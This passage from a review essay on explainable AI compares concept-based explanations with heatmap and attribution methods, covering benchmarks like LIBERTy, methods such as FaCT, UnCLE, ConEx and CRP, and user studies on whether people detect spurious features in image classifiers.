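A structural causal model, which is a set of equations, determines each fact from its causes and some random noise. GPT-4o then turns the facts into a text, following a template and the description of an invented author. For a counterfactual, one fact is changed, everything that depends on it is recalculated, and GPT-4o generates the text again with the same noise, template and author. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's predictions for the two texts.

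Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms and personal statements by job applicants. They explain five models, from small fine-tuned networks to GPT-4o, with eight methods from four families:

- **Matching** looks for a similar text in which the concept has the new value and compares the model's two predictions. The five versions differ in how they measure similarity.
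- **Counterfactual generation** asks a language model to rewrite the text with the new value.
- **Concept erasure** (LEACE) removes linearly encoded information about the concept from the model's hidden layers.
- **Concept attribution** combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV.

The table shows the average error of the estimated effects and how often the methods rank two effects correctly. Random ranking would be correct about half the time.

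| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| matching, encoder fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| matching, predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| concept erasure (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

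Matching, which doesn't use the explained model's hidden layers, did best. The two worst methods ordered the effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues tested concept attribution only as a global explanation, and matching did better there too. In two of their examples, ConceptSHAP correctly identified one of the three most influential concepts. The best matching method identified two in one example and all three in the other.

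Here too, which method does best depends on the reference. On CEBaB, an older benchmark of short restaurant reviews, people wrote the reference counterfactuals by hand, and generated counterfactuals did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model can easily imitate a human edit, whereas matching draws its examples from the same process that produced the reference texts.

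Because of that process, the test can also measure indirect effects. In the job data, gender influences an applicant's quality only through other facts, such as education and experience, so changing the gender can change the education described in the text. A model that ignored gender but used education would still show an effect of gender. An auditor may want this total effect, as with conditional Shapley values, but it doesn't isolate what the model computes from the words about gender.

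None of the eight methods scores individual words, so LIBERTy provides no comparison with feature attribution. Adding up the word scores for "gender" would miss the effects that gender has through education.

### Building the concepts into the model

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues change the network itself so that they don't have to reconstruct the prediction. In their model, FaCT, a sparse autoencoder converts a hidden layer's activations into concepts, and the rest of the network receives only the activations rebuilt from those concepts. Anything the concepts leave out therefore can't influence the prediction.

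The other layers are B-cos layers, which have no biases and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. The weights of successive layers combine into one set for the whole path, so the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. For one picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. Each concept's activation is also an exact sum of pixel contributions. On ImageNet, the concept layer reduced accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos network.

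Contributions can add up exactly to the output without showing how it would change if a concept were removed. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) multiplies the weighted sum, 3, by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0. Removing the second input raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second input's contribution is zero despite this large effect because the contribution calculation treats the cosine as a constant. Some LRP rules for attention make the same simplification.

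Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test, using 50 ImageNet classes and eight images from each. They removed concepts in order of contribution, gradient or Sobol index. Ordering by contribution made both the logit and the accuracy fall fastest, especially in earlier layers. Part of this advantage came from a few concepts that were active in every image and probably represent average features, but ordering by contribution still did better when the researchers left those concepts in place.

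The comparison with Sobol indices was uneven. CRAFT uses 32 sampling designs, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could run only 4 because FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. Even 4 designs required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

FaCT's concept scores were compared with those from attribution methods applied to the same concepts, not with pixel heatmaps. B-cos networks already had heatmaps whose pixel contributions add up exactly to the logit. FaCT's concepts rest on the same calculation as those heatmaps, so they aren't more faithful than the heatmaps. They are more faithful than concepts extracted from an already trained network, but they explain a different network.

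### LIME and KernelSHAP with objects instead of patches

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes close to scoring ordinary features and concepts with the same attribution method. Its system, UnCLE, extends several methods, including KernelSHAP and LIME. LIME hides random sets of image regions, runs the model on each altered image and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The fitted weights are the regions' scores.

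UnCLE uses whole objects, found by a segmentation program, instead of the usual small regions. It removes an object by having an image generator repaint the picture without it, rather than by masking. For texts, a language model rewrites the passage so that it no longer expresses a given topic. In separate checks, 96.8% of the altered inputs contained exactly the listed concepts they should. These checks can't detect other changes, such as different lighting in the background.

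In tests by Liu and colleagues, concept-based versions of LIME and KernelSHAP were more faithful than the ordinary feature-attribution versions. The tests removed the highest-scoring items and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's original answer. Across text, image and multimodal models, adding concepts increased this fall by 16 percentage points for LIME and 15 for KernelSHAP. For one model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures, the fall increased from 24.5 to 40.7 points with LIME and from 31.6 to 39.8 with KernelSHAP.

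The size of the regions could explain part of this gain. An object is often larger than one of LIME's fragments, but the test removes a given percentage of the items and, unlike the MCD experiment, doesn't account for the area removed. UnCLE also changes both the regions and how they are removed, so we can't tell which change helped.

UnCLE's "concepts" are parts of the input that an outside program identifies, so we can't learn anything about the model's hidden layers from them. The method is feature attribution with larger and better-chosen features, like computing one PredDiff score for all the wheels of a car.

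### Heatmaps made from concepts

Elisha and colleagues turn their concept explanation back into a heatmap so they can use the ordinary pixel tests. In their method, ConEx, GPT-4o suggests visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in photographs. The concept vector for an attribute is the average activation for segments that show it minus the average for segments that show other attributes.

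For a new image, ConEx maps where the activations match each concept's vector and multiplies each map by LRP relevance computed with the epsilon rule. It then weights each map by how much the class probability drops when that concept's region is set to zero, and adds up the weighted maps.

ConEx beat eight heatmap methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on three datasets with three networks each. On a 100-point scale, it led the best of them, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), by 0.5 to 1.3 points on insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 points on deletion. Elisha and colleagues repeated the tests with the missing regions filled with black, noise, blurring or patches from other photographs, and report that ConEx stayed ahead each time.

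They also combined their concepts with other attribution methods. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Attribution method | Insertion alone | Insertion with concepts | Deletion alone | Deletion with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.5 | 57.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.9 | 58.7 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
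| IIA | 58.4 | 59.0 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| LRP | not given | 59.2 | not given | 8.3 |

The concepts improved every method in the table, but much more when the original heatmap was weak. Elisha and colleagues state that ConEx also improves significantly on LRP alone, but they don't give LRP's score. LRP is the most relevant baseline because ConEx uses it to compute relevance.

The weighting step also gives ConEx an advantage in the deletion test. This step has already removed regions from the same image and measured the resulting drop, so the final map includes results from a small deletion test. The ordinary gradient-based heatmaps don't include that information.

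A second test, FunnyBirds, avoids the problem of filling holes by using computer-generated birds that researchers can render without a beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. Its correctness score depends on the rank correlation between the importance an explanation assigns to each part and the fall in the logit when that part is missing. ConEx scored 0.64 and the best heatmap method 0.61, which correspond to low average correlations of 0.28 and 0.22. Elisha and colleagues also gave ConEx these five parts as its concepts, so it had advance information about which parts the test would remove.

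### The choice of concepts

ConEx's lead depends on which concepts it uses. When Elisha and colleagues built the concept vectors the way ACE, ICE or MCD does and left the rest of the method unchanged, insertion scores fell to 57.4–58.2 and deletion scores rose to 9.6–10.2. All three versions did slightly worse on both tests than the IIA heatmap without concepts.

Changing the selection rules had a similar effect. ConEx normally keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and the attributes' coverage of the object meets a 20% threshold. Raising both thresholds to 40% lowered the insertion score to 57.4, and relaxing them to 5% and 10% lowered it to 56.8. These figures come from a sample of images, so small differences don't matter much, but both are again below IIA's score of about 58. The default thresholds scored best on the same kind of test that Elisha and colleagues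 used to compare ConEx with heatmaps.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that explanations of the same model can change substantially with the image dataset used to define the concepts. LRP needs no such dataset, although Shapley values and PredDiff depend on data through their imputers. If two auditors use different concept datasets and reach different conclusions, they need to check whether either explanation predicts the model's behaviour on the images they care about.

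## Do people learn more from concepts than from heatmaps?

In the experiment most favourable to concepts, people who saw concept explanations answered correctly 81% of the time, compared with 52% to 64% for people who saw heatmaps. In the least favourable experiment, people who saw concept explanations scored 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of this difference comes from how easily people could match something in the explanation to the question they had to answer.

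### Captions or pictures?

The TCAV paper tested how well people read heatmaps. Kim and colleagues printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one dataset every caption matched its picture, and in others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

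Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at heatmaps from two of these networks, one trained on captions that were always right and the other on captions that were always random. Half the heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and half from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. For each class and method, a worker saw four photographs with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

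The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. For cabs, both networks had relied mainly on the picture. But the workers thought the caption mattered more to the first network, and they saw no clear difference for the second, which couldn't have learned anything useful from its random captions.

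None of the workers in this experiment saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues computed the scores themselves for the concepts "picture" and "caption" and compared them with the workers' ratings. The scores did match the networks' behaviour. Yeh and colleagues, who include Kim, later described the experiment as showing that 52% of users were right with heatmaps and that users were almost always right with TCAV scores. The original paper doesn't support this, because its 52% is a share of judgements, not of people, and it describes no group that used TCAV.

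People would probably do well with TCAV here because they would only have to compare two numbers. But we could also add up a heatmap's scores inside and outside the caption and show people those two totals. The experiment gives a good reason not to make people estimate such totals by eye, but it doesn't show that they need concepts.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. A type of aneurysm that is more common at level 2 had a high TCAV score for level 1, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight at level 1. Supporters of concept-based explanations hope for this kind of use, but the example involved only one doctor and no comparison with a heatmap.

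### A black border

Achtibat and colleagues showed concepts and heatmaps to comparable groups of people. They trained two VGG-16 networks. In the first network's training data, only photographs from 30 classes had a black border, so the border was a clue to the class. In the second network's training data, every photograph had the border, so it was useless as a clue. All the test photographs had the border. Cropping it out lowered the first network's logit by at least 20% in every photograph they used, and changed the second network's logit by less than 2%.

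The experiment had 125 Mechanical Turk workers, randomly assigned to five explanation methods with 25 workers for each. Every worker saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and said whether the border had influenced the prediction. The workers also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
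| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP (concepts) | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

CRP's lead of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with LRP is more informative. CRP is LRP with the relevance split up by channel, so the 24-point gap between them probably doesn't come from a difference in how they assign credit.

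However, the CRP group saw much more than a split heatmap. Their display showed the four most relevant concepts in one layer, each with its own heatmap, the matching part of the photograph, example images and a short text label. A program called MILAN generated the initial labels, and Achtibat and colleagues refined them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a frame or a dark edge would almost have revealed the answer. No group saw the LRP heatmap with labels, or the labels alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the labels.

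Some of the heatmaps were also poor evidence, regardless of who read them. SHAP divided each photograph into 100 regions, and the border ran through many of them. Removing one region leaves most of the border in place, so each piece can get a low score, like the redundant bits in the OR network. LRP and Grad-CAM usually shifted relevance towards the edge when the border mattered, but they sometimes also highlighted the edge for the network that ignored the border.

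Workers in every group too often saw an influence from the border. The CRP group recognised 89% of the cases in which the border had an influence, but also saw one in 27% of the cases in which it had none. For the Grad-CAM group, the figures were 75% and 47%.

The clarity ratings are almost the reverse of the accuracy ranking. People found LRP the clearest of the five methods and CRP the least clear, even though CRP was the most useful. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP may have overwhelmed some people with information. Those who used Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although they did no better than guessing.

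A border is also an easy concept to recognise. Achtibat and colleagues show several other CRP explanations that they found difficult to interpret themselves. In one, for a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the face, and it wasn't obvious which responded to the fur and which to the eyes.

### How much does a heatmap help?

Doing better than a heatmap means little if heatmaps hardly help. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared LRP heatmaps with no heatmaps at all. Their 64 participants had to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, they first saw 12 similar ones with the network's results: six in which it had found the animal, three in which it had missed it and three in which it had reported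 an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples. (Independently of this, half saw the network's numerical scores.)

Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without were right 55.1% of the time (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer per person. The heatmaps drew people's attention to features the network was sensitive to, but this helped them little with new photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond explanations of single predictions.

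Their result may underestimate LRP, because they used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in a VGG-16 network. In the 2019 tests described earlier, heatmaps made with that setting lost much of the information about which class was being explained. They had chosen LRP over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred LRP's outlines of objects to LIME's patches. The clarity ratings for CRP show that such preferences can be unreliable.

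Concepts don't always improve on this weak baseline. In the fox experiment, people who used CRAFT did slightly worse than people given no explanation.

### Flaws that nobody mentioned

In the experiments with captions and borders, the question itself named the suspicious feature. An engineer checking a new network usually doesn't have that hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without it. (Kim, who introduced TCAV, is one of the authors.)

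The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on a spurious signal, something in the picture that has no real connection with the breed. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or a list of the most influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

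| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, sound model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2, and it did so only when participants were warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the concept method was the only one that worked, and that it worked only for people who knew what to look for.

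After a warning, the median rating for the flawed classifier was one point below that for the sound one, both among people with SmoothGrad and among people with TCAV. The TCAV group rated both classifiers one point lower than the SmoothGrad group did. These medians don't clearly show that TCAV helped people tell the two classifiers apart better than heatmaps did, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the question.

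Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations without human participants. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a network flawed if adding the same signal to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and sound if it changed fewer than 10%.

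Four kinds of heatmap were compared with an ideal one that put all the relevance on the tag. On the dog photographs, their similarity to the ideal was between 0.71 and 0.88 for flawed networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for sound networks that ignored it. The heatmaps therefore marked the tag almost as strongly when it had no effect. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes in flawed networks and didn't falsely detect the tag in sound ones. Neither TCAV nor the heatmaps reliably detected the blurred background.

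TCAV succeeded only because someone had included the tag in its list of concepts. The scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and sound networks. Someone who tests a bone-age network only for medical concepts could therefore get normal results even if the network relies on hospital tags.

Heatmaps have a similar limit, because they can't mark a tag in an image that doesn't contain one. But an engineer who looks at heatmaps for many training images will eventually find some with tags. SpRAy found the unsuspected borders in aeroplane images by sorting such a collection of heatmaps.

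*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation for this purpose. A good score could show that an explanation contains a trace of the spurious correlation, but only an experiment with people can show whether they would notice it.

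### Concepts without names

The strongest evidence against concepts comes from *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022). (Sixt and a co-author also wrote the 2019 criticism of LRP.) The study used computer-generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The animals differ in leg position. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to the type of animal, but background and posture were not.

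After watching tutorial videos, participants had to decide whether each of five attributes was relevant to a trained network. They saw one of three displays:

- **Image grid:** 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's logit. It shows only inputs and predictions.
- **Counterfactuals:** pictures that change gradually until the network's answer changes.
- **Concepts:** rows of five example images with the region for each concept highlighted. The method was adapted from ICE and found the concepts automatically.

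The researchers analysed the 192 of 240 participants whose written answers showed they had understood the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leg position | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| colour | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| block shape | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
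| posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| all five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The concept group did worse than chance on every attribute, so the display seems to have misled people. More than four fifths of the group thought the background mattered, and more than half thought the position of the legs didn't.

Two of the "correct" answers are debatable. Changing the shape of the blocks reversed 3.9% of the network's predictions, and changing how far the animal bent reversed 3.6%. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant and bending as irrelevant because shape pushed the logit in a consistent direction, whereas bending pushed it either way. But leaving out both attributes doesn't raise the concepts' average, which is still 32.2% for the other three.

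The participants' comments help to explain the result. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and one complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Concepts should have an advantage over heatmaps when features occupy the same pixels, as colour and shape do. This display lost that advantage because it showed each concept as a highlighted region, much like a heatmap.

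The concepts themselves may also have been poor. The researchers extracted ten and showed the five most strongly correlated with the logit, but those correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.34. The display didn't name the concepts or indicate which animal each one supported, whereas CRP users had both labels and relevance scores. The experiment therefore gives reason to be cautious about unnamed concepts found by matrix factorisation, but it is weaker evidence about concepts in general. It also had no heatmap group, so it can't show that heatmaps would have worked better. Sixt and colleagues had designed the pictures to be difficult for heatmaps too.

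Earlier tests of automatic concepts were often less demanding. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), which introduced ICE, asked Mechanical Turk workers to name concepts in their own words and measured how consistent the names were. Consistency matters because people can't discuss a concept that each of them sees differently. But people can agree that a concept is "fur" without learning whether the network needs fur to recognise a dog. Sixt and colleagues object that such tasks don't measure what users have learned about the model.

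### How many concepts can people check?

Named concepts cause a different problem when an explanation lists many of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations that predict a network's answer from a weighted list of named objects. One explanation of the answer "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table and assigns points to 35 more objects.

All the participants had to work out which of four possible answers the network had given for a photograph. A list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts was shown to 125 of them, who ticked the ones they could find in the photograph. The computer used their ticks to calculate a score for each answer. A comparison group saw ten example images for each answer instead of the concepts.

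| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| example images | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the highest score belonged to the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation gives the network's answer when every concept is ticked correctly, so a participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100%. The errors came from overlooking objects or ticking the wrong ones. In practice, an explanation can also be wrong about the network, which would lower the scores further.

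Eight concepts outperformed example images by 4.8 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. This experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer concepts to examples, which took less time. Like the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy, it had no heatmap group.

Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts after being told how often each version explained the network correctly. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but people missed more than a quarter of the concepts even with a list of eight.

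The limit matters less for methods that recognise concepts automatically. A CRP user doesn't have to tick anything, because the method has already measured which channels were relevant, but someone still has to work out what those channels represent. In one layer of VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues needed an average of 58 of the 512 channels to account for 85% of the positive relevance, and 100 channels for 95%. Switching off the top 14 lowered the network's confidence by 85%, so a shorter list can cover much of what the prediction depends on. Participants in their user study saw only four channels, which were enough to spot a border but would leave out much of the evidence for an ordinary prediction.

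Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred concepts to heatmaps and examples because concepts resemble human reasoning. This preference is a reason to expect people to use concept explanations if they have them, but it doesn't show that they will understand the network better. In the border experiment, people rated the concept explanations the least clear.

### Knowing what to look for

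Concepts helped people most when they knew which feature was suspicious and could find it in the explanation. The CRP users knew about the border, and their display had labels. The TCAV users who rejected the flawed dog classifier had been warned. Sixt and colleagues also named the five attributes in advance, but their participants had no reliable way to tell which attribute a highlighted region represented. Knowing the candidate features is therefore not enough if the explanation doesn't describe the network in terms of them.

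People who can name a suspicious feature can often test it without an explanation. To find out what the right answers were in their own experiments, Kim and colleagues removed the captions, Achtibat and colleagues cropped the border, and Adebayo and colleagues added the spurious signal to other pictures. In the border experiment, cropping separated the two networks in every photograph, because the researchers had chosen only photographs where it did, while people given CRP explanations were right 81% of the time.

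Cropping the border is a simple form of occlusion, and a PredDiff score for the whole border would measure nearly the same thing. When the suspected feature is known and visible, researchers should therefore compare concept explanations with such a test, not only with heatmaps that people read by eye. The case for concepts is stronger when the feature is hard to remove from the image. For example, a person's apparent age is hard to delete from a portrait, but TCAV needs only example photographs of older and younger people.

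Finding a feature to suspect in the first place is harder, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether concepts help with it. Unlike TCAV, the methods CRP, MCD and CRAFT don't need a list of suspected features. But Achtibat and colleagues told their participants about the border, which they acknowledge may have affected the result. None of these experiments compared automatically discovered concepts with heatmaps for people who had no idea what was wrong with the network.

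Such an experiment would need a group that sees heatmaps with the same kind of text labels, so that any benefit from the labels isn't attributed to the concepts. It would also need a group that sees randomly chosen concepts, since randomly highlighted words were nearly as helpful as real heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment. A third group should see clustered heatmaps like SpRAy's.
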